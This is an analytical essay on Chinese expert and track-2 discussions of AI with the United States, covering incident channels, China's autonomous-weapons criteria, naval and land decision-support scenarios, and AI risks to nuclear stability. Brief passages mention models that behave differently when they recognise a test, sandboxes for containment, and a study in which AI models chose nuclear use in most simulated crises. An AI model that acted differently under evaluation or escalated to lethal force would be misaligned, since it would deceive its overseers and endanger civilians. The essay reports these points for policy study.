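Of Xiao Qian's proposals, the incident channel most closely matches later official policy. In an essay written before the May 2026 summit, she called for better communication about major AI incidents and for joint discussion of safety testing. The essay appears in English in the CISS collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Four months after the summit, the leaders agreed on an incident channel, and by November Bessent was discussing testing. Xiao's argument that dangers such as AI-enabled cyberattacks cross borders also resembles what officials now say. But others had similar ideas, and hotlines have been a standard response to dangerous technology since the Cuban missile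 crisis. The industry analyst Paul Triolo proposed a crisis-management mechanism, and MacCarthy and Schonander suggested that the two governments contact each other about urgent developments between meetings.

MacCarthy and Schonander explain the revival of official talks differently. They say the turning point came on 7 April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. The presidents agreed to resume talks only five weeks later, so the announcement explains the timing much better than a dialogue that had been running for more than six years. Although Brookings published their article, MacCarthy and Schonander don't credit the Brookings dialogue.

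The people involved in the 2026 talks also suggest that the talks did not grow out of track 2. Treasury Secretary Bessent was the main American spokesman on AI, and the September discussion took place within the trade consultations, whereas the private track 2 teams were mostly security specialists.

The track 2 dialogues probably gave both countries a group of people who already knew one another and written definitions that an official could use at short notice, rather than preparing the official talks as a whole. A core participant in the dialogues was among the people the state broadcaster's account consulted when trying to work out what the November talks would cover. The first item the account listed, what counts as a serious loss of control, overlaps with the risk terms that the private teams had been defining since early 2025. We don't know whether any negotiator read the glossaries,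 and a summary report with an official's comments on it would be far better evidence than similar wording.

### Objections to track 2 talks

Unofficial talks may simply carry government messages, and the Chinese team has given some grounds for suspecting this. Zhu Qichao worked for a military university and Hao Yinghao for a state-owned defence electronics group. Fu Ying spent part of her December 2020 speech on Xi's message to the G20 and the foreign minister's initiative on data security. American participants had also worked for their government, though Allen and Kahl no longer did when they represented Brookings.

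The usual reply is that the Chinese participants' official ties serve the dialogue's purpose. Hass and Kahl wanted to learn how each side makes decisions about AI in national security, and a Chinese philosopher with no ties to the army could not have told them. An official message can be valuable if the listener recognises it as official. The risk is that an American will mistake a prepared position for a personal opinion, or one professor's opinion for a signal from Beijing. Repeated meetings with the same people reduce that risk somewhat, because participants can notice when someone's position changes.

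The talks could also leak useful knowledge. Each side learns about how the other decides to use its weapons, which interests intelligence agencies as well as academics. The risk is fairly low while the talks use invented scenarios and published glossaries, but it grows as they shift towards frontier models. Sheehan has suggested technical exchanges on how to test systems that behave differently when they recognise a test, and on how to build sandboxes that can contain a model. A method for detecting a dangerous ability might help somebody develop it. But a poorly contained Chinese model could harm Americans, so the United States has an interest in Chinese laboratories testing and containing their models well. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, however, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, and MacCarthy and Schonander want model access kept off the official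 agenda as well.

The hardest objection to answer is that the participants lack authority. Private experts can't commit a government to anything, and in China they may even need permission from above to discuss a subject seriously. Kyle Chan of Brookings said in October 2026 that official talks matter because they come with Beijing's agreement to take part, a "green light from the top". Sun accepts much of this and describes track 2 as a supplementary channel, useful for building an expert consensus that can eventually support official talks.

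There is still a reasonable case for the private channel, given the record since 2024. The official AI talks lapsed for about two years after Geneva, through a change of American president, while CISS and Brookings completed at least three rounds. Official authority did not guarantee a result either, since the delegations in Geneva left without an agreement.

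## Autonomous weapons and battlefield decision support

Much of what Chinese academics argue about AI in conventional war starts from their government's own definition of the autonomous weapons that states should ban. China presented this definition in 2018 to members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The fullest version is in China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states would ban by treaty, and "acceptable" ones, which each state would regulate in its own way.

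### Five criteria and a drone that can turn back

A weapon counts as unacceptable only if it has five characteristics at once, which excludes some weapons that choose their own targets. A loitering munition, for example, is a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives and explodes. Suppose a crew launches one to attack air-defence radars. The drone chooses a radar and attacks without human approval, but it would not count as unacceptable because the crew can recall it at any point before the dive.

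| Criterion | What China means by it | Does the munition meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Enough explosive or other means to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | Probably not, because the crew can intervene |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop the weapon once it starts | No, because the crew can recall it |
| Indiscriminate killing | The weapon kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, because it looks only for radars |
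| Evolution | The weapon learns by itself and gains abilities beyond human expectations | No, if its software stays fixed |

The munition clearly meets only one criterion, even though it selects and attacks a target without further human action, which is what most people mean by an autonomous weapon. Without its recall function, nobody could stop it after launch, but the ban still would not cover it because it would attack only radars and would not learn.

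The last two criteria narrow the ban the most, so a state could accept it and give up very little. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, so a weapon that kills regardless of its target would be unlawful even without a new treaty. Armies also seem to have little reason to want a weapon that develops in ways their commanders do not expect.

The munition is less clearly "acceptable". Acceptable weapons must remain under human control and comply with the laws of war, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. A recall order needs a radio link, which an enemy may jam. A munition that loses its link would fail the test for acceptable weapons without becoming unacceptable, and China does not explain how states should treat weapons that fit neither category. The drafting adds some uncertainty because China says the characteristics are "not limited to" these five. China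 also invites more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution.

### Defences and criticism of the definition

China's official argument begins with the "killing chain", the steps from observing a target to attacking it. China argues that autonomy in one step does not necessarily make a weapon indiscriminate, and that a reconnaissance drone can be highly autonomous without harming anyone. It therefore says a general ban could weaken legitimate defence and restrict peaceful technology. It also warns that a broader discussion would produce more disagreement and make any result harder to reach.

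Some Chinese diplomats deny that the definition is narrow. Delegates interviewed for *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (Qiao-Franco and Bode, 2023) expected rapid progress to soon produce weapons with no human oversight, especially in the United States. Qiao-Franco and Bode, however, think the definition sets an extremely high threshold for regulation. *China's position on autonomous weapons*, an online essay that quotes the interviews, points out that drones with autonomous targeting already exist and that Turkey has probably used one. The delegates' argument is a reasonable case for banning future weapons early, but it doesn't justify leaving existing ones out of the ban.

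Xu Peixi of the Communication University of China defends Beijing's position on autonomous weapons in the first issue of a journal from Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026). Xu calls it "more balanced and open" because China recognises their dangers without stigmatising all military AI. Russia, by contrast, warned against rushing to a definition, and the United States argued that existing law applied and that smarter weapons could spare civilians.

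Xu also reports that in 2018 China doubted whether the existing laws of war were enough. It asked whether such weapons could tell soldiers from civilians and keep force proportionate, and who would be responsible for their actions. These are good questions, and they apply equally to the munition in the example, because a crew with a recall button may not notice in time that the drone has selected a radar beside a hospital. China's legal doubts therefore support much broader rules than the ban it proposes.

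Gerald Mako of Cambridge University makes a similar criticism in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). He argues that requiring all five characteristics excludes many emerging weapons, including some China is developing, and that commanders are harder to hold responsible when a weapon is largely but not fully autonomous. Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, had already criticised the 2018 version as very narrow. Mako adds that China reveals little about its legal reviews of new weapons, though he says much the same of other major powers.

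In 2022, seven European countries proposed outlawing lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. That ban would probably not cover the recallable munition either. It might cover a weapon that nobody can control after launch but that attacks only certain targets, which China's proposal would not ban. The Europeans also wanted states to commit to appropriate human control over the remaining weapons, whereas China would let each country choose its own measures.

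In the same Fudan journal, Li Yan of CICIR, the institute under the Ministry of State Security, goes beyond the official position by calling for a ban on autonomous lethal attacks without human supervision. This ban would cover far more than the official position does, because it doesn't require the weapon to be indiscriminate or to learn by itself. Li also wants people to keep the ultimate decision, which might rule out the munition in the example if that means approving each attack. A scholar at a state security institute can evidently publish a stricter standard than the government's, at least as a general principle.

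China's narrow definition has not yet been tested in treaty negotiations. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs says China supports negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". In November 2025 China abstained on a UN resolution in favour of urgent work on an instrument, while the United States and Russia voted against it. A year later, CCW members agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains open. Løvold blames the United States and Russia, and does not describe China's part, in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). As long as other countries block negotiations, China can support a treaty in principle without having to defend its five criteria in detail.

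### Whose ethics and whose control

The official definition is only part of a wider Chinese debate. In *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026) use official, military and academic sources to give the first systematic account of that debate. They reject the idea that Chinese writers dismiss ethics, and identify three principles in those writers' approach to it.

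One principle is that ethics depends on sovereignty and is not universal. In its 2022 paper, for example, China tells weapons developers to observe "national or regional ethical norms" and leaves the details of regulation to each state. Two armies could then apply different standards to the same weapon without either breaking an agreement.

Another view is that the Party should lead human control of weapons. In Western debates, human control usually means that a soldier or commander makes a moral and legal judgement about an attack. In China the army also answers to the Party, so a weapon that acts on its own is a political problem as well as a humanitarian one. According to an article in The Runway, an Australian air force publication, Chinese military publications consistently call for human commanders to keep final decisions and responsibility.

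The same article argues that China is relying more on AI because Xi's purges have removed many experienced commanders, and that political pressure distorts the data the systems depend on. An officer could therefore keep the final decision but depend more and more on software that uses bad data.

The third principle is strategic ambiguity, which lets China cooperate abroad while protecting its national security. The phrase "when the conditions are mature," for example, leaves Beijing to decide when that moment has come. But it is hard to prove that the vagueness is deliberate, because diplomats also write vaguely when their ministries disagree or when nobody knows how a technology will develop.

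*China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025), a Dutch report written for the LeidenAsiaCentre, gives a more pragmatic picture, describing China's general approach to AI as "prudent but accommodative". Officials make room for economic development and add safeguards as problems appear. Ministries compete, experts and companies have real influence, and technical and economic needs matter more than ideology in most decisions. The report names both CISS and I-AIIG among the institutions active in policy discussions.

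Qiao-Franco and van Beek also see Chinese diplomacy as partly defensive. As the United States restricted trade and blacklisted Chinese AI companies, Chinese ambassadors at the UN accused Washington of seeking "absolute military superiority". In their view, Beijing's statements on military AI reflect a fear of containment as well as concern about the weapons themselves.

The two studies differ partly because the Leiden report deals mainly with civilian AI and has only a short passage on weapons, while Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson concentrate on war. A professor who can help a ministry soften a rule on chatbots probably has much less influence over the army, which answers to the Party's Central Military Commission, not the civilian ministries. The Leiden finding that policy is open to outside experts is therefore weak evidence about military AI. The report's account of China's insecurity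 is more useful on that subject, because a government that fears falling behind has an obvious reason to keep its options open.

### Two scenarios with European experts

Much of the danger in conventional war does not depend on how autonomous weapons are defined. A ban on those weapons would not cover decision-support systems, which recommend action but leave the formal decision to a person. CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue addressed both kinds of system in their four meetings with European experts in 2024 and 2025. The participants included people from think tanks, international organisations, universities and technology companies.

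The discussions covered one scenario at sea and one on land. The published summary outlines the scenarios and lists possible confidence-building measures separately, so readers must partly infer which measures address which failures.

In the maritime scenario, a decision-support system misidentifies a civilian vessel. A naval patrol might, for example, use software that combines radar tracks, radio signals and camera images. If developers trained the software on too few examples of local fishing boats, it could label an ordinary boat as hostile. An officer who has usually found the system reliable might accept the label, a tendency known as automation bias, and would have only a few minutes to reconsider.

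Testers could catch the error before the navy adopts the system if they test it on the traffic it will meet. The officer could catch it by calling the boat on the radio or waiting for a clearer view. A coastguard or fisheries agency might know immediately whose boat it is, but participants worried that agencies and countries had no standard way to communicate and coordinate during such an incident.

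The most useful confidence-building measure would be an agreed channel between maritime agencies, with a standard message for checking a vessel's identity or reporting a mistake. It could prevent an attack if used in time, and afterwards it could help persuade the other country that the attack was an error. The participants also wanted countries to exchange information about technical weaknesses. That would help at an earlier stage, but a navy has good reason to hide which ships its software confuses, because an opponent could use that information to disguise its vessels.

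The summary also recommends slowing down AI-assisted decisions at critical stages. This seems sensible, and a navy could do it without anyone else's agreement, but it is much harder for a crew that believes a missile may be on its way. Chinese experts have raised the same problem elsewhere. According to Lawfare, they fear that the speed of AI-enabled operations could make a conflict escalate out of control, and that systems nobody can fully explain will make miscalculation more likely.

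In the land scenario, an AI-enabled weapon causes unintended harm in a conflict zone. In discussing who was responsible, participants considered the algorithm, the operator and the people who oversee decisions. They also separated technical design standards from operational policies, which helps trace the source of the failure.

Suppose developers have tested a weapon's ability to recognise armoured vehicles only in open country, and it destroys a civilian lorry. If the attack took place in open country, the failure probably lies in the design or the testing. If a commander sent the weapon into a crowded town, the failure lies mainly in that decision. An operator who saw the lorry and had time to cancel the attack would share the blame. Without a record of what the weapon detected and who approved its use, the developers, commander and operator could each blame the others.

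Legal reviewers could catch the problem before the weapon enters service and limit where the army may use it. A commander could enforce those limits, and an operator could stop an individual attack. The best confidence-building measure would probably be a peacetime exchange about how each army tests its weapons, keeps records and assigns responsibility. Countries at war are unlikely to share a weapon's records with each other, so this measure would help them less than the maritime channel would help two countries trying to avoid a war.

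After four meetings, the summary records consistent agreement on two core points, that the risks are urgent and that dialogue should continue. This is a modest result, but the scenarios give officials something more specific to discuss than "human control", because in both a person is formally in charge and civilians may still die.

CISS has since discussed the subject with a wider group. Its October 2025 symposium included a session on AI in armed conflict, and the experts came from nine countries, including Russia, Israel and Pakistan but not the United States (CISS, 2025). A symposium panel that included scholars from Peking University and Fudan discussed military AI and international law.

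### Jiang Tianjiao on Anthropic and the Pentagon

Participants in the European dialogue also discussed the role of private companies, which may weaken a government's direct control over important technology. This became a practical problem in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the American military use its language model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the government told the relevant agencies to phase out the company's products.

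Fudan's Jiang Tianjiao discussed the dispute in a China Daily interview, which his university summarised in English. In *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Jiang (2026) said that current large language models are not predictable, stable or secure enough for direct use in lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. An error on the battlefield could kill civilians and make international conflict more likely. Jiang also argued that America's effort to integrate AI deeply into its forces could conflict with international law and start an arms race. He wanted international red lines soon, and better communication between the major powers.

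Jiang's technical argument is stricter than China's official definition. China's proposed ban would not cover a weapon guided by a language model if its operators could recall it, but Jiang would still consider the model unfit for the task. The argument applies to every country, since a Chinese language model may misread a battlefield just as an American one may, but Jiang directed his criticism of policy at the United States.

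Jiang's case has two weaknesses. His objection is based on present defects, so it weakens as models improve and would no longer apply if engineers made them reliable enough. A lasting ban needs another reason, such as the principle that a person should answer for each decision to kill. His objection to the *direct* use of language models in weapons also does not cover the more likely case of a model that summarises intelligence or suggests targets to an officer. The maritime scenario shows how such advice can lead to the same result.

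Jiang's comments also suited Beijing. On 11 March, six days before Fudan posted its summary, a defence ministry spokesperson said that all relevant weapon systems must remain under human control. According to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), the spokesperson was answering a question about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI. Jiang gave reasons, which the ministry did not need to do, and his point about reliability is sound even if it was convenient.

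### The silence about China's own programmes

Civilian Chinese scholars write much less specifically about the People's Liberation Army (PLA) than about the US military. Xu reports that eight AI companies signed contracts in May 2026 to put AI on the US military's most highly classified networks, but mentions no Chinese military programme. Jiang's interview, as Fudan summarised it, is about American policy. The CISS scenarios don't identify any country's forces, which is normal in an unofficial dialogue, so they also provide no detail about the PLA.

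Some Chinese discussion of the subject is public. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 in which PLA officers and other defence experts discuss the obstacles their own side faces. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence website, identifies roughly 57,000 *PLA Daily* articles since 2018 on AI, command or Party control. Researchers working for foreign organisations also cover the subject directly. Yuan (2026), in a paper for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, reviews the PLA's work on AI, from decision-making to nuclear command, and the difficulties of integrating it.

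It seems that military authors can discuss the army's problems in their own journals, while civilian professors mostly avoid them. The need for permission is probably an important reason. The 2015 rules on think tanks require approval to publish research that touches on national security, and a professor at Fudan has little to gain from testing what the rules allow.

Information about the United States is also much easier to find. American companies announce military contracts, and Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon took place largely in public, so a Chinese scholar can write a well-sourced article about it without access to secrets. No comparable public record exists of what a Chinese AI company has refused to do for the PLA.

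Many Chinese experts also measure their own country against the United States. Jinghan Zeng (2025), in *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, finds considerable admiration for American leadership in AI and a focus on catching up rather than overtaking. For a country trying to catch up, American programmes are both a threat and a model, so they would attract attention even if Chinese scholars could write freely about the PLA. Criticising Washington is also politically safe.

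The scholars' silence about Chinese weapons programmes weakens their proposals more than their analysis. Jiang can be right about language models without naming a Chinese weapon, but a call for red lines is less convincing to an American official when it does not say which Chinese programmes would have to stop.

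## AI and nuclear stability

China puts some of its nuclear missiles on trucks and submarines to make them harder to find and destroy. This helps preserve its "second-strike capability", the ability to retaliate after an attack. China depends heavily on this capability because it has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and promises never to use them first. Chinese academics therefore often worry in their writing that AI will help the United States find the missiles.

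Ding and Jiang (2025) make this case at length in *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability*. Ding Yi works at the Shanghai University of Political Science and Law, and Jiang Tianjiao is the Fudan scholar who criticised the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic. They borrow two ideas from American Cold War strategists: crisis stability, which is high when neither side expects to gain much by striking first, and arms race stability, which is high when one side's new weapons give the other little reason to add its own. The article came out of a project on AI in American nuclear weapons, under Shanghai's social science planning programme. The project's focus may partly explain why the article examines AI in American nuclear command but not in China's.

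### From detection to crisis

The argument has four steps:

1. AI improves the tracking of mobile launchers and submarines.
2. A smaller arsenal becomes less sure to survive a first strike.
3. Its owner builds more weapons or prepares to launch them sooner.
4. Crises become more dangerous.

Satellites, drones, ground sensors and intercepted signals produce far more data than analysts can review. Software can sort the data, recognise likely launch sites and flag unusual activity. Ding and Jiang cite an account in which American stealth drones secretly drop sensors and software turns the results into a constantly updated picture of missile bases and patrol patterns. They also cite a 2018 Reuters report on a secret Pentagon programme that used AI to look for hidden nuclear missiles.

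Destroying most of an arsenal is more tempting if missile defences can stop the rest. Ding and Jiang argue that AI will improve both American attacks and American missile defence, so fewer Chinese missiles would survive and each would be less likely to get through.

A country in this position can add launchers and warheads, or it can plan to fire before an attack lands, a policy known as launch on warning. This saves the missiles from destruction, but leaders have to act within minutes on sensor reports that may be false. Ding and Jiang suggest that China ask all nuclear states to give up launch on warning. They present China's newer missiles as a response forced by Washington. These include the DF-41, a mobile intercontinental missile that can carry several warheads.

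Chen Qi of CISS and Zhu Rongsheng had set out much of this argument by 2019. *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023) translates their article and many others. Chen and Zhu wrote that AI only has to weaken confidence in retaliation, not destroy the basis of deterrence completely. This makes the argument harder to refute, since fear alone can produce the last two steps even if AI never finds every missile.

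### A hundred launchers

A simple calculation shows why small improvements in tracking could matter. Suppose a hypothetical country has 100 launchers, and an attacker finds and destroys each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. The expected number of survivors is 100 × (1 − *p*), and the chance that none survives is *p*¹⁰⁰.

| *p* | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives | Launchers needed for 10 expected survivors |
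|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | Practically zero | 20 |
| 0.9 | 10 | About 1 in 38,000 | 100 |
| 0.97 | 3 | About 1 in 21 | About 333 |

Raising *p* from 0.9 to 0.97 cuts the number of surviving launchers by 70 percent, so a country that wanted ten to survive would have to more than triple its force. Missile defence makes its position worse. If each surviving launcher fired one missile and defences stopped half of them, the chance that nothing got through at *p* = 0.97 would rise from about 5 percent to about 22 percent. An attacker would still probably suffer a nuclear strike, so attacking would be reckless, but the threatened country might find those odds frightening enough to start expanding its force.

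The calculation leaves out many factors, including the launchers' movement. An attacker has to find a launcher, track it until a weapon arrives and then destroy it. A *p* of 0.97 requires about 99 percent success at each stage. If the launchers moved often enough to cut successful tracking to 80 percent, *p* would fall to 0.78 and about 22 launchers would survive.

Decoys also help the defender. An attacker with 100 weapons facing 100 real launchers and 100 convincing fakes would not target about half of the real ones.

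The assumption of independence is the least realistic part, because one tracking system would probably watch many launchers and its failures would be correlated. In an extreme case, the system has a 97 percent chance of working perfectly and a 3 percent chance of failing completely. The expected number of surviving launchers is still three, but either none or all 100 survive. The defender would have much more reason to fear losing everything, while the attacker would risk retaliation from the whole force. Neither side could test the system in advance against the other's real arsenal.

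### Chinese doubts about finding the missiles

Some Chinese scholars think the first step of the argument is too pessimistic. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong argued in 2020 that AI could in theory improve surveillance but would not fundamentally change how well major powers' nuclear weapons survive or penetrate defences. Cai Cuihong of Fudan and Dai Liting reached a similar conclusion in 2022, at least for the short term. They pointed to limited data and the difficulty of analysing it, and expected AI to matter more in conventional war. Cai and Jiang, who disagree on this point, both belong to CGAIG.

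Chen Xi, Ge Tengfei and Song Daoqing think AI threatens second-strike forces, but they noted in 2021 that a country could hide its mobile launchers, change their design, or contaminate the data an AI system learns from. Su and Yuan found that Chinese experts were confident overall that strategic stability could hold, partly because nuclear powers protect their forces with hardened sites, concealment and spare capacity.

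AI has improved enormously in the several years since these judgements were made, but better software can't make up for gaps in satellite coverage. Ding and Jiang offer little evidence that American systems can follow a Chinese launcher continuously. One of their examples is a university project that found suspected air-defence sites in satellite images. Another is an upgrade to an American nuclear communications system, which they say consisted of modern data storage and memory. Their evidence gives China good reason to worry, since it shows that the United States wants better tracking and is paying for it, but it falls well short of showing that a disarming strike is becoming practical.

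### Three levels of risk

Nuclear war is probably more likely to start by accident than through a planned disarming strike. Qi Haotian, an associate professor at Peking University, considers both in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026), which separates the risks by the level of warfare at which they arise. CISS reprinted the essay in its June 2026 collection, alongside articles by its own scholars.

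At the tactical level, AI speeds up intelligence, guides drones and shortens the time between spotting and firing at a target. Competition is most direct here, but the effects are relatively limited unless an incident spreads. At the operational level, commanders use AI to combine information from different services and regions and to allocate firepower. The fighting could then move too fast for them to control, or the technology could "seduce" them into escalating. At the strategic level, the stronger side may be tempted to destroy the other's nuclear forces, while the weaker side faces a "use it or lose it" dilemma.

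An incident could move through all three levels. Suppose a drone wrongly reports an attack, and a theatre command system then recommends a strike on a missile base. If the base is struck and holds both conventional and nuclear missiles, the country that owns it may think a nuclear first strike has begun. Ding and Jiang warn that AI may misinterpret such ambiguous sites. China itself contributes to this ambiguity. Ding and Jiang list the DF-17 among platforms that may carry nuclear weapons, but the Chinese state media report they cite calls it a conventional missile.

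Qi argues that control over the launch button is only a small part of the problem. AI is "embedded" at many points in a large system of people and machines, so a leader who makes the final decision may still depend on AI.

Ding and Jiang expect leaders to rely on AI because of automation bias and because nuclear decisions allow very little time. They cite reports that Israeli operators of Lavender, an AI system that picked out suspected targets in Gaza, did little more than approve its choices. Software would also have few real nuclear crises to learn from, and an enemy could feed it false signals.

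They also claim that American developers would build hostility towards China into the software, making it recommend attacks more often. This claim is much weaker because they cite no test of any such system. In later work, Jiang mentions a King's College London study in which advanced AI models used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises. The study is better evidence of a general danger, but it doesn't show how a military command system would behave, or that American models are worse than Chinese ones.

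Qi proposes a hotline for establishing whether an AI-related anomaly is real, local, spoofed or spreading, without trying to settle blame or resolve the whole crisis. Officials would quickly exchange a few facts, such as when the incident occurred, what it affected, how confident they were about its cause and what they had done to contain it. The proposal is more precise than the incident channel the two governments agreed on in September 2026, but it would still depend on officials admitting a malfunction when doing so was most embarrassing.

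Qi is also more even-handed than Ding and Jiang. Qi thinks both countries want to use the technology to shift the balance in their favour, rather than merely protect what they have. Qi's article *超越二元论* (2025) ("Beyond dualism"), which uses strategic nuclear risk as one of its cases, adds that countries differ in their willingness to cooperate because they perceive a risk differently. Beijing may see a tracking programme as preparation for a first strike even if Washington considers it ordinary intelligence work.

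### The white paper and China's build-up

In November 2025, China's government published its first white paper on arms control in 20 years. The State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) names AI, missile defence, space and cyberspace among the developments "reshaping the traditional strategic offense-defense dynamic". Its argument is close to the academic one but much less detailed. The Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* compares the white paper with its 1995 and 2005 predecessors and calls the 2025 paper's full chapter on emerging fields a "qualitative leap".

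*Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (Jiang, 2026) gives a Chinese reading of the white paper in a brief for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, a security organisation in Seoul. Jiang expects China to take a more active part in arms control for new technologies, and writes that Beijing blames the danger on the "unilateralism of specific countries" rather than on the technologies themselves. Beijing's position is politically convenient because it lets China develop the same technologies while asking the United States to change its behaviour.

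The white paper's section on military AI says that all relevant weapons must remain under human control but doesn't mention nuclear command. The nuclear section says China is improving its early warning, missile penetration, rapid response and survivability. Early warning can give leaders more time to check a report and can also support launch on warning, but the text doesn't say which use China intends.

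It also commits China to keeping its nuclear forces at the "minimum level required for national security". That minimum could rise considerably without breaking this commitment. In the worked example, a country that wanted ten surviving launchers would need 100 at *p* = 0.9 and about 333 at *p* = 0.97.

American officials and analysts complain that China is expanding its arsenal quickly while revealing little about it. The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that China had more than 600 operational warheads and would have more than 1,000 by 2030. China's white paper on arms control gives no total. It says that openness about intentions and policies matters most, and describes China's promise never to strike first as the country's most practical form of transparency. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* says the document "tries hard to square"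 the growth of the arsenal with China's image as a responsible supporter of arms control.

AI can't explain much of China's nuclear build-up so far. Chinese state television was already describing the DF-41 missile in 2017, when the Pentagon began Project Maven, its programme for analysing video with AI. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, Chinese analysts have long named American missile defence as one of the main reasons for the build-up. AI may strengthen that motive, but Ding and Jiang overstate its role when they treat Chinese weapons as a reaction to American AI.

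Their best answer to the complaint about secrecy is that a smaller arsenal depends partly on concealment to survive. Publishing launcher locations would help an attacker, and better AI would make that information more useful. This is a good reason to conceal where the weapons are, but a much weaker one to conceal how many China has. Uncertainty about the number encourages American planners to assume the worst.

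### Wider and deeper human control

In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the principle that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao of CISS suggests widening it in two ways. China and the United States could persuade Britain, France and Russia to adopt it, and could promote joint statements at the UN. They could also extend it to other strategic weapons with a strong deterrent effect, although experts would first have to decide which ones, perhaps in track 2 talks.

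Sun also wants experts to deepen the principle by dividing nuclear systems and possible conflicts into separate steps, identifying the risk at each step and agreeing on "red lines", or uses of AI that both countries rule out. Sun doesn't say what the red lines should be, but other Chinese scholars have proposed limits that could serve as red lines.

| Step | What AI could do | Possible limit | Who proposes it |
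|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of an attack | Sort sensor data and flag possible launches | No cyberattacks on these systems and no poisoning of their data | Jiang |
| Advice and decision | Summarise events and suggest a response | Several layers of human checking | Ding and Jiang |
| Delivery | Steer an uncrewed aircraft or vessel | No nuclear weapons on uncrewed platforms | Jiang; Long and Xu |

Long Kun and Xu Nengwu went further in 2022 and called for nuclear states to prohibit AI in nuclear command. Sun considers a complete ban unrealistic and says that both countries should also consider the benefits of AI. Sun doesn't elaborate, but Jiang lists some. AI can speed up nuclear command, give leaders a clearer picture of events and help the system keep working under attack. A ban would also have to define what counts as AI in systems that already use a lot of automation. Sun's position is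 more practical, but it makes the negotiations harder because the two countries would have to agree on many separate uses.

Jiang wants a ban on uncrewed nuclear platforms to start as a promise not to deploy them around the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea, and later become a treaty. China and the United States would also use their own contacts to approach other nuclear states, with China talking to Pakistan and the United States to India. Cai Cuihong also supports "AI-related red lines in nuclear command", according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Cai's doubt that AI exposes missiles is consistent with worrying about bad advice in a crisis.

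Jiang also reports a Chinese view that a policy of no first use reduces the time pressure created by AI. A country that intends only to retaliate can wait until it is certain it has been attacked. But waiting is safe only if enough weapons will survive, and better tracking puts that in doubt. No first use would therefore help more if the Chinese sceptics are right about survivability than if Ding and Jiang are.

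It is unclear whether officials take up such proposals. Qi says that track 2 talks on military AI have had "tangible policy impact" but doesn't identify a decision they affected. In 2021 SIIS and the Carnegie Endowment published a joint report on cyberattacks and nuclear command, but Jiang says the warnings from that dialogue did not appear in any policy the two governments agreed on.

### Checking promises about software

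Even a precise red line would be hard to verify. Ding and Jiang explain that nuclear inspectors have traditionally checked physical things such as missiles, test sites and nuclear material. Military AI consists largely of software, which a country can hide in ordinary computing facilities and change soon after an inspection. Inspectors with full access might still not understand how a model had learned or what it would do in a crisis. Private companies make verification harder because they develop much of the technology and want to sell it widely.

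Some limits would be easier to check than others. Satellites might spot an uncrewed bomber, although they could not easily tell whether it carried a nuclear weapon. Outsiders would have almost no way to tell whether officers were following a rule to spend ten minutes checking a computer's advice. Sun accepts that verification and mutual distrust are serious obstacles, and recommends developing the existing principle before moving to substantive military talks or technical cooperation.

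Jiang likewise admits that the brief's eight recommendations "fall far short" of credible and verifiable assurances. One recommendation, that each country review the safety of its own nuclear systems, partly avoids this problem. Engineers could test how the software handles false alarms, make sure that people can shut it down, and build a parallel system in case it fails. China and the United States could do this without trusting each other, and each would be safer if the other did it too.

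## Peking University, Fudan and Shanghai on US–China relations

The AI rivalry between China and the United States extends beyond weapons. Scholars at Peking University and in Shanghai study which country has the better chips, models and researchers, how American restrictions harm China, and where the two governments could still cooperate. The most candid study, published by Peking University's Institute of International and Strategic Studies in January 2022, disappeared from the web within a week.

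### The 2022 report on decoupling

Decoupling means cutting ties between the two countries' technology industries, for example through export bans, investment controls and limits on scientific exchange. The institute's *China-US Strategic Competition in Technology* compares what each side stood to lose from it. Normile reported in *A Beijing think tank offered a frank review of China's technological weaknesses* (2022) that Wang Jisi, then the institute's president, oversaw the study, with a doctoral student and two research assistants. They presented the eight-page paper as a shortened version of an interim report.

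According to IISS and PKU, Wang sat on the foreign ministry's policy advisory committee from 2008 to 2016 and directed a strategy institute at the Central Party School until 2009.

The method is easiest to follow in *The Coming Technology Picture* (Wang, 2023), a closely matching English text published a year later. The team chose information technology, AI and aerospace because each matters for both trade and national security. In each field they compared the two countries' technological strength, security disputes, training of talent, influence over technical standards, and exposure to decoupling. They drew on citations, patents, research spending and the movement of researchers. The Chinese report gave no supporting data, so readers could not check how the team had weighed a lead in patents against a lag in chips.

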